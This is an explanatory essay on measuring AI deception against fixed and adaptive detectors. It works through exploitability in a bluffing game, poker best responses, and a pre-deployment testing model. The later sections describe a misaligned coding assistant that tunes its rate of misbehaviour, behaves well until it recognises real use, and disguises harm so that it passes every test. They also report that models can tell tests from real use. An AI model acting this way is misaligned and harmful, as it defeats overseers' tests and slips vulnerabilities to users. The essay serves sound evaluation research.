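# Measuring deceptive capability against adaptive rather than fixed detectors

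## What a deception score measures, and against whom

In AI research, deception usually means trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some result. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines "strategic deception" in nearly the same way. This definition excludes honest mistakes but doesn't require a lie, since a player who changes the subject with a true remark may also be deceiving. Researchers measure how well a language model deceives by setting it against someone who tries to catch it. They then tend to report the outcome as a property of the model, as in "model X deceives successfully 60% of the time".

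That figure describes a specific pairing of deceiver and detector. The *deceiver* is the player or model that tries to make another party believe something false. The *detector* judges whether the deceiver is deceiving, and can be a person, another language model, a small classifier, or an opposing player in a game. A detector that watches an AI system's outputs or internal states while the system works is called a *monitor*. With a different detector, the 60% may become 20% or 95%, even though model X hasn't changed.

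A deception score also depends on whether the detector was adapted to the deceiver under test. A *fixed detector* does not change in response to that deceiver, while an *adaptive detector* has been trained, tuned or chosen in response to it. The limit of adaptation is the *best response*, the strategy that does best against one given, unchanging opponent. Freezing one side makes the best response much easier to search for, because the two-player contest becomes an ordinary optimisation problem for one player. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a paper on the bluffing game Liar's Poker, relies on this simplification, and a compact neural network was enough to train against a frozen copy of the program under study. Outside small games, the search is still incomplete and yields an *approximate best response*, the best counter-strategy that a limited search or training run finds.

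### The usual scores

For example, a detector might classify 200 statements, 100 deceptive and 100 honest, and flag 40 of the deceptive ones and 10 of the honest ones. The deceiver's *success rate* is 60%, because 60 of its 100 deceptive statements were not flagged. *Detection accuracy*, the share of all statements classified correctly, is 65% (40 plus 90, out of 200). The *false-positive rate*, the share of honest statements flagged, is 10%.

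If the same detector is adjusted to flag more statements, it might catch 80 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 50 of the 100 honest ones. Its accuracy is still 65%, but the deceiver's success rate has dropped from 60% to 20% on the same statements. A success rate is therefore almost meaningless without a false-positive rate, because a detector that flags everything reduces any deceiver's success rate to zero. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most published tests of such defences omit the false-positive rate, and gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour. Accuracy can also mislead when deception is rare. If one statement in a hundred is deceptive, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

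*AUC* measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random deceptive case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. If two deceptive statements get suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones get 0.6 and 0.2, the deceptive statement ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. But a monitor in use needs a threshold, and detectors with similar AUCs can perform very differently once one is set. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared probes (classifiers that read a model's internal activations) with monitors that read only the text of what an AI agent does. In one test environment, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987 and the best text monitor had 0.977. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more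 of one agent's sabotage steps than a text monitor did.

The most common deception score in games is the *win rate*, the share of games a model wins in the deceiving role. But deception may contribute little to those wins. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, found that ratings computed from wins in the game Among Us tracked a model's skill at detecting impostors but barely tracked its skill at deceiving others as an impostor.

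An *Elo rating*, borrowed from chess, is a number inferred from wins and losses that predicts results within a pool of players. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, rate each impostor against the average rating of the crewmates it met. The expected chance of an impostor win is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rc − Ri)/400)),

where Ri is the impostor's rating and Rc the crewmates' average. An impostor rated 1600 facing crewmates who average 1500 should win 64% of the time. Under their update rule a win then adds about 12 points and a loss removes about 20. If every crewmate in the pool became better at spotting impostors, the impostors' ratings would fall without any change in the impostors. Elo improves on a raw win rate by correcting for which members of the pool a player happened to meet. It cannot correct for the pool.

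### Two questions inside one number

Suppose a deceiver pads its lies with detail and succeeds 60% of the time against a detector that checks only for hesitation. An engineer notices the padding in the transcripts and builds a detector that checks for it, which cuts the deceiver's success to 15% at the same false-positive rate. A second engineer instead studies the original detector and trains the deceiver never to hesitate, which raises its success against that detector to 95%.

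| Deceiver's success rate (invented figures) | Detector as first built | Detector tuned to the original deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver as first built | 60% | 15% |
| Deceiver tuned to the original detector | 95% | unknown |

The 15% is evidence about the deceiver, specifically how far a tailored detector can reduce its success. The 95% is evidence about the detector and how far a tailored deceiver can reduce its accuracy. The original 60% measures neither, though people routinely read it as a measure of whichever one they had in mind.

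Game researchers call this kind of weakness *exploitability*, which is roughly how far a strategy's result against its best-responding opponent falls below what optimal play would guarantee. The drop from 60% to 15% is not quite the deceiver's exploitability, because it is measured from the first match's result rather than from what optimal play would guarantee. The deceiver and the detector can differ widely in exploitability. Both can also be poor and still produce a respectable score, because a deceiver full of tells will do well against a detector that is blind to them.

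The table's empty cell, where both sides have adapted, is harder to fill. The result there can't be predicted from the other three cells. It depends on which side adapted last and on each side's *adaptation budget*, meaning the data, rounds, access or computation it had for adjusting to the other.

### How a fixed opponent misleads

A weak detector makes a deceiver look skilled, and a deceiver that has not adapted makes a detector look reliable. The second error gets less attention. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars carried software that recognised an official test and switched to a low-emission mode. The test presumably worked fairly well on cars that nobody had designed to cheat it, but its record on those cars did not show how well it would work against a manufacturer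 that knew the procedure.

Some of the clearest numbers come from bargaining, which is related to deception but distinct from it. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had six language models each split 100 units with an opponent. Both sides had costs of 30, so an even split left each with a profit of 20. An ordinary opponent did about equally well against all six models, with average profits between 20.25 and 22. For each model, the researchers then searched for the opponent instructions that earned the most against it, leaving the model itself unchanged. The opponent's profit rose to 39.10 against GPT-5.2 and to 65 against GPT-OSS-120B, although the ordinary opponent's profits against those two models had differed by only a quarter of a unit. A profit of 65 means the opponent took 95 of the 100 units, which left the model worse off than if it had walked away.

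Each condition had only 20 games, and the interval around the GPT-5.2 figure is wide, from about 25 to 53, but the gap between the two models is still hard to attribute to chance. The opponents found by search also used deceptive commitments, among other tactics, without any instruction to deceive.

The tailored opponent need not be the stronger model. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B got steadily better at exploiting it. When the same kind of training was used against an agent that the researchers had built to reward cooperation and retaliate against exploitation, the learner ended up cooperating. A failed attempt at exploitation like this one gives information that a good result against a fixed opponent does not, as long as the attempt was serious.

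Fixed detectors are still useful, though a score against one detector doesn't measure general skill at deception. These detectors are cheap to run, and they let researchers compare many deceivers under identical conditions. If a company uses one particular monitor and the monitored model doesn't adapt to it, the company needs the score against that monitor. Worst-case figures can also understate how well a deceiver would do in practice, since few real detectors get thousands of transcripts from the model they face.

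### Capability and tendency

A model may be able to deceive but seldom do it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a model's capabilities as what it would usually succeed at if it tried, and its propensities as its behavioural tendencies. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) found that the two diverged in a game that lets players choose whether to be a secret saboteur. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, chose the saboteur's role about 5% of the time but was the best of twelve models at it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, of the same generation, chose it about 80% of the time but was less effective.

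The tendency to deceive also varies widely among newer models. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) privately told one of four players which room was dangerous, without instructing it to deceive. They defined deception broadly enough to include keeping quiet. Although every model faced the same mix of opponents, the share of runs in which the informed player deceived the others ranged from 6% to 100% depending on the model. When the researchers told all four players that one of them knew which room it was, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. So a model's tendency to deceive, too, depends on what its opponents know. But a model could deceive in every run and still do it so clumsily that any attentive listener would notice.

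Exploitability concerns capability, which is the subject here. To measure it, the experimenter assigns the model the deceiving role, instead of letting it choose whether to deceive, and scores how well it carries out the role. The model's choices can still affect the result. A model that refuses the role or plays it half-heartedly will get a low score whatever its ability, and the experimenter cannot tell from the score alone whether the model refused, held back or lacked the ability.

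### Why so much of the evidence comes from games

Computing any of these scores requires knowing which cases were deceptive. This is difficult outside games because, as Smith and colleagues argue, the label depends on what a model believes and what it is trying to achieve. In a *social deduction game* such as Mafia, Werewolf or Among Us, a hidden minority deceives a majority that tries to identify it, and the rules assign the roles and determine what is secret. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), for example, two of the eight players are werewolves, and the researchers can check every player's suspicions against the assigned roles. The rules also determine who won, so researchers don't need another model to judge the outcome.

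Smith and colleagues propose a design that needs no labels for individual lies. Two equally able players compete in a game in which lying is sometimes advantageous, and each should win half the time. One player then gets a lie detector. If that player now wins more than half the games, the detector helps, and the size of the increase shows how much.

The labels that games supply are crude because they attach to roles, while deception happens in particular statements. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust. Agarwal and colleagues deal with this by having each speaker privately mark its own statements as honest or deceptive, so their detection accuracy is only as reliable as those self-reports. A detector trained on Werewolf may also learn to recognise the werewolf role rather than lying, so Smith and colleagues suggest testing it on related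 games and on variants of the same one. Olson and colleagues suspect that models have absorbed strategy guides for famous games in training. I think most evaluators would tolerate these defects in a measurement of capability, as long as nobody equates skill at Werewolf with skill at deceiving a company's auditors.

Another advantage of games is that they have a theory of the worst case. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain result however the opponent plays. That result is a benchmark that does not depend on the choice of opponent. Computer poker researchers needed such a benchmark because a program could do well against its rivals in a competition and still lose heavily to an opponent built to beat it. They began to compute that opponent and report how much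 it won.

AI evaluators have come to the same idea through a similar worry, that a model able to recognise a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Kovařík and colleagues show how a safety argument can fail when it treats the model's behaviour as fixed. Their argument applies to any model that behaves as if it were reasoning strategically, whether or not it has intentions or desires.

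## Exploitability defined: a bluffing game and a pre-deployment test worked by hand

Exploitability is a distance measured from a point that von Neumann's theorem supplies. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions for two-player zero-sum games. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game, and it can include chance, such as "bluff one time in three". Let u(x, y) be player 1's average payoff when player 1 uses strategy x and player 2 uses strategy y. Player 2's average payoff is then −u(x, y).

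The *game value* is the most that player 1 can guarantee:

V = max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ]

Player 1 finds each strategy's worst result against any opponent, then picks the strategy whose worst result is best. By von Neumann's theorem, reversing the order of these two steps gives the same value, so neither player loses anything by committing first.

The *best response* to x, written BR(x), is the strategy for player 2 that makes u(x, y) as small as possible. The *exploitability* of x is the gap between the game value and what x earns against that opponent:

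δ₁(x) = V − u(x, BR(x))

If the gap is zero, no opponent can hold x below the game value. Player 2's strategies have a gap δ₂(y) of the same kind, measured from −V. Timbers and colleagues add the two gaps to get a quantity called *NashConv*:

NashConv(x, y) = δ₁(x) + δ₂(y)

NashConv is zero exactly when x and y form an equilibrium. V enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and NashConv equals the combined earnings of the two best responders. A researcher can therefore calculate it without solving the game first, although finding the best responders is a large computation in full-size poker.

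Papers define "exploitability" differently. Timbers and colleagues define it as NashConv divided by the number of players, which averages over both sides. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) defines it for a single strategy, as with δ above. The single-strategy version suits deception better because an average would mix the deceiver's weaknesses with the detector's.

### A bluffing game

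A small poker game illustrates these quantities. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, analyse a general form of it, called Basic Endgame, and trace the study of such models to a 1938 book by the mathematician Émile Borel. In the version here, two players each put one chip in the pot. Player 1 draws a card that is equally likely to be a winner or a loser, and looks at it without showing player 2. Player 1 can then check or bet one more chip. If player 1 checks, the card decides who takes the pot. If player 1 bets, player 2 can either fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, and after a call the card decides who takes all the chips.

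A bet with the losing card is a deception, since it works only if player 2 wrongly believes that the card is good. Player 1 is therefore the deceiver and player 2 the detector, and a call is an accusation. The deceiver's net result in chips is:

| | Detector folds | Detector calls |
|---|---|---|
| Winning card, deceiver bets | +1 | +2 |
| Losing card, deceiver bluffs | +1 | −2 |
| Losing card, deceiver checks | −1 | −1 |

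Betting with a winning card never does worse than checking, so the deceiver always bets with one. The two remaining choices are the probability b that the deceiver bluffs with a losing card and the probability c that the detector calls a bet.

A winning card earns 2 when the detector calls and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + c. A bluff earns −2 when the detector calls and +1 otherwise, an average of 1 − 3c. A losing card therefore earns b(1 − 3c) − (1 − b), or −1 + 2b − 3bc. The two cards are equally likely, so the deceiver's expected gain per game is half the sum:

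½(c + 2b − 3bc)

To find the equilibrium, we collect the terms in c, which gives ½[2b + c(1 − 3b)]. At b = 1/3 the bracket multiplying c is zero, and the deceiver earns 1/3 of a chip per game whatever the detector does. Collecting the terms in b instead gives ½[c + b(2 − 3c)]. At c = 2/3 the deceiver earns 1/3 whatever it does. The deceiver can guarantee itself at least 1/3 and the detector can limit its loss to 1/3, so the game value is 1/3.

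Ferguson and Ferguson call this the indifference principle, meaning that each side mixes its actions so that the other gains nothing by choosing differently. The bluffing rate leaves the detector indifferent in this way. At b = 1/3, one bet in four is a bluff. A call costs one chip and can win the three already in the pot, so a detector that calls is right one time in four and breaks even on average.

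### Three deceivers and several detectors

One deceiver never bluffs (b = 0), a second bluffs at the equilibrium rate (b = 1/3), and a third bluffs with every losing card (b = 1).

| Deceiver's average gain | Against c = 1/2 | Against c = 1 | Against a best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 (detector never calls) | 1/3 |
| Bluffs 1 time in 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 (any detector) | 0 |
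| Always bluffs | 0.50 | 0 | 0 (detector always calls) | 1/3 |

An evaluator using the detector that calls half the time would rank the constant bluffer first and the player who never bluffs last. The detector that always calls reverses this order, and the unexploitable deceiver ranks in the middle both times.

Even the best possible fixed detector cannot separate the three deceivers. It calls two times in three, and all three earn 1/3 against it. Timbers and colleagues give a simpler example from rock-paper-scissors, where picking at random is optimal but only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. An optimal opponent guards against every strategy, so it does not exploit obvious mistakes.

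The usual success rate for deception is an even worse measure than average winnings. The share of bluffs that go uncalled is 1 − c, which does not depend on b. The equilibrium player and the constant bluffer both get half their bluffs past the first detector and none past the second. A similar effect may explain a finding in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025). The researchers trained two programs against each other in a simplified form of poker. One program bluffed more often than the other, but about the same share of each program's bluffs succeeded. The researchers took this as a sign that bluffing is a feature of the game rather than the algorithm. But the success rates would also match if the two programs folded about equally often, and the researchers found that both responded to apparent bluffs in much the same way.

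In the worst-case column, by contrast, a player who never bluffs is as exploitable as one who always does, because a detector who knows that every bet is honest can fold every time and lose only the initial chip. Exploitability is 1/3 − b for bluffing rates b below 1/3, and (3b − 1)/6 for rates above it, so each percentage point below 1/3 raises exploitability twice as much as each point above it. A deceiver who bluffs half the time gives up only 0.08 chips per game in the worst case, while one who bluffs a tenth of the time gives up 0.23.

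Two players can be equally exploitable without being equally skilled, however. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both can be beaten every time, so both are maximally exploitable. The researchers suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the weakness.

The bluffing game allows a rough version of that measurement. Suppose a detector calls bets to learn the deceiver's habits. Against an equilibrium bluffer, the chance of seeing eleven winning cards in a row is 0.75 to the eleventh power, or about 4%, so a detector that sees such a run can be fairly sure it faces someone who bluffs less than that. Spotting the constant bluffer takes roughly forty calls, if the detector accepts a 5% risk of error either way, because it has to tell a 50% share of bluffs from a 25% share. These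 two deceivers therefore have the same exploitability but require quite different adaptation budgets. The detector sees the deceiver's cards only when it calls, so one that usually folds may never collect the data it needs.

A best response is also a poor general-purpose detector. The best reply to a deceiver who never bluffs is never to call, but a deceiver who notices this can bluff every time and win a full chip per game. That makes "never call" exploitable by 2/3, the highest exploitability in the game. Caen and colleagues note that a best response can be highly exploitable if it is based on a wrong model of the opponent. In an evaluation, a best response is used to measure one particular deceiver. A designer who wants a good detector has to allow for further counter-moves, for instance by adding each new counter-strategy to a pool.

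### What the benchmark depends on

The game value of 1/3 belongs to one set of rules. In the general version that Ferguson and Ferguson solve, the winning card comes up with probability p and the bet has size s, while each player still puts in one chip at the start. As long as p is below (2 + s)/(2 + 2s), the equilibrium is:

- bluffing rate: [s/(2 + s)] × [p/(1 − p)]
- calling rate: 2/(2 + s)
- game value: 4p(1 + s)/(2 + s) − 1

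If the winning card comes up only a quarter of the time and the bet is one chip, the game value is −1/3, so a deceiver who loses a third of a chip per game is playing perfectly. If both cards are equally likely but the bet is two chips, the value rises to 1/2, and a deceiver who wins a third of a chip per game is making mistakes. A raw score is therefore meaningful only when compared with what optimal play would earn under the same conditions.

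In equilibrium, the detector's calling rate does not depend on p, so the detector accuses no less often when honest bets are common. Only the deceiver adjusts to p, bluffing less when winning cards are rare.

The benchmark also depends on what the detector can observe. Ferguson and Ferguson note that players give things away through hesitation or mannerisms, and that a player who is unaware of such a "tell" cannot allow for it. Suppose the deceiver hesitates before every bluff and at no other time, and the detector has noticed. The detector now calls the bluffs and folds to everything else. The equilibrium bluffer, who could previously guarantee 1/3 of a chip per game, now loses 1/6, and the constant bluffer loses 1/2. Never bluffing was badly exploitable before, but it now breaks even, which is the best any strategy can do with that tell.

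Exploitability is therefore always relative to a stated set of information. A deceptive language model that is hard to exploit when the detector reads only its text can be easy to exploit when the detector also reads its internal activations, because the added information in effect creates a different game.

### A test before release

In the bluffing game, the detector adapted to a fixed deceiver. Kovařík and colleagues work through the reverse case, in which the deceiver adapts to a fixed detector. A company has built an AI coding assistant and wants to know whether it will deliberately put security vulnerabilities into the code it writes. The company runs 1,000 tests and, if it finds no vulnerability, releases the system, which people then use 10,000 times. Before testing, the company considers the system equally likely to be aligned, in which case it always writes secure code, or misaligned,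 in which case it behaves as if it gained something from each vulnerability in real use.

The simplest analysis assumes that a misaligned system inserts vulnerabilities at a fixed rate, say in 1% of its answers. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is then 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. An aligned system always passes. The odds that a passing system is misaligned therefore fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000, and the company would probably think it had tested enough.

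Suppose instead that the system's misbehaviour rate is whatever serves it best, given the company's rule. Each vulnerability in real use is worth 1 to it, while secure code and not being released are both worth 0. The system cannot tell a test from a real request, so it has to misbehave at the same rate p in both. Its expected payoff is the chance of passing multiplied by the number of vulnerabilities it can then introduce:

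(1 − p)^1,000 × p × 10,000

A higher p means more vulnerabilities after release but a smaller chance of release. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − p = 1,000p, so the best rate is p = 1/1,001. At that rate, the chance of passing is (1,000/1,001)^1,000, or about 37%.

Of 200 systems, half of them misaligned, all 100 aligned ones pass and so do about 37 misaligned ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passing system is misaligned is 37/137, or about 27%. After release, a misaligned system will introduce about ten vulnerabilities. The tests and results are the same as in the simple analysis, but the chance that a passing system is misaligned is several thousand times higher.

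With a fixed 1% rate, each extra test makes a clean record more reassuring. If the system adjusts its rate, 10,000 tests would lower it to 1 in 10,001, but the chance of passing would still be about 37%. The company would be as unsure as before about which kind of system it had, though it could expect one vulnerability after release instead of ten.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, treat the problem in a fuller model and separate these two effects. Testing can *screen* misaligned systems by catching them, and it can *discipline* the rest by making them behave better in use. "Imperfect recall" is game theorists' term for the assumption that the system cannot tell whether its tests are over. *Friend or Foe* (2025), an economics paper on delegating decisions to an AI that may be misaligned, summarises their result: with enough tests, the tester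 does as well as it could have hoped to. Chen and colleagues find that if the tester can't commit to a testing policy in advance, testing can still screen out misaligned systems, but it helps only under imperfect recall.

The figure of 27% is less sturdy than the derivation might suggest, because it assumes that secure code in real use is worth exactly nothing to the misaligned system. Let each such answer be worth w, on a scale where a vulnerability is worth 1. The formula that Kovařík and colleagues give for the best rate becomes

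p = 1 − [1/(1 − w)] × (1,000/1,001)

If w is just 0.001, the formula gives a rate below zero, which means that the system does best by never misbehaving, because it would lose more by missing release than it would gain from a vulnerability. It passes every time and does no harm, yet the company still thinks it 50% likely to be misaligned, the highest figure in any of these cases. If w is −0.001, so that writing secure code is very slightly unwelcome, the best rate doubles to about 1 in 500. Only 14% of misaligned systems then pass, and the chance that a passing system is misaligned drops to 12%, but each misaligned system that passes does twice as much damage.

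### When tests do not look like real use

All this assumes that the system can't distinguish tests from real requests. The table below repeats the two results above and adds the extreme case that Kovařík and colleagues describe, in which the system always can. It also includes two cases in between, with invented figures. Secure code is again worth nothing to the system.

| Misaligned system | Chance of passing | Chance a passing system is misaligned | Vulnerabilities in use, if released |
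|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves at a fixed 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Picks its best rate, sees no difference | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises 9 tests in 10 | 37% | 27% | 100 |
| Recognises 1 real use in 100 | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Always knows which is which | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

If the system recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, only about 100 of the company's 1,000 tests can reveal misbehaviour. The system's best rate of misbehaviour then rises tenfold, to about 1%. The company can offset this by running ten times as many tests.

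Real requests that the system can recognise as real are a worse problem. If one real request in a hundred contains something that could never appear in a test, the system can behave perfectly until it meets one. It then passes every test and misbehaves about 100 times after release, and more tests of the same kind do not help. Kovařík and colleagues call this waiting for a green flag. On their model's assumptions, waiting becomes the system's best policy once such requests make up about 1 in 1,001 of the total, and adding tests lowers that threshold.

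Current systems can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three companies' product lines, the newest model tested did best, and the companies have since released stronger ones. Because the models were asked, these results don't show whether a model would consider the question during ordinary work. Some do raise it unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation.

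It is hard to place these models in the table, though. An AUC describes how well a model separates typical cases, while the green-flag strategy requires only a few unmistakable ones. An AUC of 0.89 is compatible with many unmistakable cases or with none. Something that happens once in a thousand requests would probably not appear in a sample of 333 real transcripts, yet that rate is already enough to change the system's best policy.

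The company may also fail to recognise harm when it sees it. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option, *pretend*, for harmful behaviour that looks to the company exactly like good behaviour. It is worth less to the misaligned system than an open vulnerability but more than secure code, so the system never has a reason to write secure code. The formula above still applies, with w now standing for the value of disguised harm. Once that value exceeds about a thousandth of the value of an open vulnerability, the system always chooses *pretend*. It then does some damage on every use but passes every test, so its record is identical to that of the harmless system for which misbehaviour was not worth the risk.

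Kovařík and colleagues intend their models as illustrations and warn against reading too much into them. For example, they say it would be a mistake to conclude from the case with indistinguishable tests that a large enough test set can make the harm as small as one likes. That is true in the model but false wherever harm is disguised or real uses are recognisable. The model is useful mainly because anyone using it to argue that a system is safe has to write down their assumptions, such as a fixed 1% rate, so that other people can challenge them.

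### False alarms

The testing model assumes that an aligned system never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that it accidentally introduces a vulnerability once in a thousand answers. It then passes all the tests about 37% of the time, almost exactly as often as the misaligned system that picks its best rate. The company couldn't use a clean record to tell the two apart, and it would reject most of the aligned systems it tested. To avoid rejecting them, it would have to tolerate some failures, which would let a misaligned system introduce vulnerabilities more often and still pass.

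False alarms also undermine the definition of exploitability, which requires one side's loss to be the other side's gain. In the bluffing game this holds even for mistaken accusations, because a detector that calls a winning card loses an extra chip to the deceiver. Outside poker, a false alarm usually hurts both parties. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models an inspector who checks whether a state is keeping to an arms control treaty. The state benefits from an undetected violation and is penalized for a detected one, but a false alarm harms both the state and the inspector.

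Without false alarms, the inspector can deter violations fairly easily. If the penalty is four times the gain from cheating, a detection probability just above 20% makes cheating unprofitable on average. When false alarms are possible and the inspector can choose whether to inspect, perfect compliance cannot be an equilibrium. If the state always complied, inspections could produce only false alarms, so the inspector would do better not to inspect. But then the state would gain by cheating. Avenhaus's solution is for the inspector to commit publicly to inspecting every time, at a false-alarm rate high enough to deter violations. Under that rule the state complies. Commitment matters here because the game is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, it would make no difference, by von Neumann's theorem.

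"Best response" is now ambiguous for an evaluator. It can mean the detector that lowers a deceiver's success rate the most, which is one that flags everything. It can also mean the most useful detector, which balances catches against false alarms according to how much harm a false alarm does. One remedy is to fix the false-positive rate and then look for the detector that catches the most deception at that rate. This gives a usable worst-case figure, but a different one for each rate, and there may be no game value to compare it with.

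### More than two players

Social deduction games raise a separate difficulty because their players form teams. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Hidden-Role Games* that the usual notion of equilibrium is too weak for teams, because it requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A team can be stuck with a bad joint plan that no single member can improve.

Von Neumann's theorem also fails, so it matters which team commits first. If the hidden minority had to reveal its strategy first, the majority could agree on a password that the minority did not know, and anyone who failed to give it would be exposed at once, which would spoil the game. For this reason, Carminati and colleagues make the majority commit first and let the minority respond with full knowledge of the majority's plan. An evaluator measuring the exploitability of one deceiver at a table of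 eight must similarly decide whether the other players adapt one at a time or as a coordinated group, and whether they can talk privately. Each arrangement can give a different worst case.

Carminati and colleagues prove that the problem does reduce to a two-player zero-sum game when players can send private messages, the hidden team makes up less than half of the players, and its members coordinate as if they were one player. They used the result to solve versions of Avalon, a game in which hidden traitors try to sabotage a group's missions. With five players and no special roles, the majority wins 30% of games under optimal play. It wins 67% if one of its members is Merlin, who knows who the traitors are but loses the game for the majority if the traitors identify him.

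A model that wins 60% of its games as a traitor is below the optimal 70% in the basic version and far above the optimal 33% in the version with Merlin. Both benchmarks assume that the majority also plays optimally. This matters for language models because optimal majority play is likely to rely on exchanges that look more like cryptographic protocols than conversation. Players who only talk may well win less than 30% of games in the basic version, so traitors who win more than 70% against them need not be especially good liars.

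## Best-response measurements of poker programs

Two-player poker is a zero-sum game with no teams to complicate the worst case, and bluffing is a normal part of it, so the definition of exploitability applies directly. However, exploitability was difficult to compute. From 2006, researchers compared poker programs mainly through the Annual Computer Poker Competition, in which the entries played long matches against one another. The ranking in a competition depends on who enters, and the results can be non-transitive (A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C). Nobody knew how much any of the serious entries would lose to an opponent built to beat it.

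The programs discussed here play two-player Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. In *limit* hold'em the rules fix the size of each bet, while in *no-limit* hold'em a player can bet any amount up to their whole stack of chips. Before each hand one player puts in a forced bet, the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the unit used for poker figures below unless otherwise noted. A player who folds every hand loses 750, the average of 1,000 and 500. A professional hopes to win about 50 from a weaker opponent. Because the players swap positions after every hand, the game value is zero, so a program's exploitability is the amount a best-responding opponent wins.

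### Exact best responses in limit hold'em

The textbook way to compute a best response visits every state of the game. Limit hold'em has nearly 10^18 states, so a computer that examined three billion a second would need about ten years. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut the time to about a day.

The best responder in their calculation knows the program's whole strategy but can't see its cards. At each point in a hand, it needs to know how likely the program is to have got there with each possible pair of private cards. The main speedup comes from reusing these probabilities, since the program acts the same way whatever the best responder holds. The researchers followed the bets and the face-up cards, and at each point worked out the best action for each of the 1,326 possible hands at once. They estimate that this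 alone made the calculation about 110 times faster. They also sorted the hands by strength to avoid comparing every pair of hands, and merged deals that differed only in suit. The remaining work split into 24,570 independent pieces, which 72 processors could finish in just over a day.

With the cooperation of the programs' authors, they then measured seven entries from the 2010 competition. Rockhopper was the top-ranked program.

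| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| Hyperborean (bankroll version) | −1 | 141 |
| Hyperborean (runoff version) | −3 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

The first five programs' results against Rockhopper differ by at most 9, but their exploitability ranges from 135 to 399. The competition's top program was more than twice as exploitable as a program it narrowly beat.

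PULPO is the most interesting case for deception. It never randomised, so it always played the same cards the same way in a given situation, and an opponent that knew its rules would have known exactly which hands it bluffed with. It still won the 2010 bankroll event, which rewarded the program that took the most from the whole field. Johanson and colleagues describe PULPO as accepting larger worst-case losses in return for larger winnings from weak opponents.

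The measurements also contradicted a common view among experienced players that very aggressive betting is a mistake that works only against weak opponents. For a 2008 match against human professionals, the University of Alberta's poker group had made an aggressive version of its program by training it as if every win paid 7% extra. That version was slightly less exploitable than the one trained on the true payoffs (227 versus 235). The researchers suggested that the altered payoffs may have masked other errors, but they had no firm explanation.

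Those other errors came from simplification. The full game was too large to solve in 2011, so designers solved a smaller version that grouped similar hands together, then used that solution in real play. More training always made a program less exploitable in the simplified game, but in the real game its exploitability fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Johanson and colleagues call this overfitting. A deceiver trained against one narrow family of detectors could presumably overfit too, becoming ever harder for that family to catch but easier for others.

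Even the best program in the table was exploitable by 135, over two and a half times what a professional hopes to win. But Johanson and colleagues note that an opponent would be unlikely to win that much without knowing the program's complete strategy in advance.

### How small is small enough

Four years later, the Alberta group used the same calculation to show that limit hold'em was essentially solved. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe the program, Cepheus, in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of their 2015 announcement. Cepheus learned by playing against itself, shifting after each pass through the game towards the actions that would have earned more. After 1,579 passes, which took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines, its exploitability had fallen to 0.986.

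To decide whether 0.986 was close enough to zero, the researchers imagined someone playing the perfect counter-strategy for 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. A single hand's result has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over 61 million hands has a standard error of about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. A one-sided test at 95% confidence multiplies this by 1.64, giving a threshold of about 1.05 thousandths. Since 0.986 is below that threshold, someone with that edge could play for a lifetime and still not be confident of having one.

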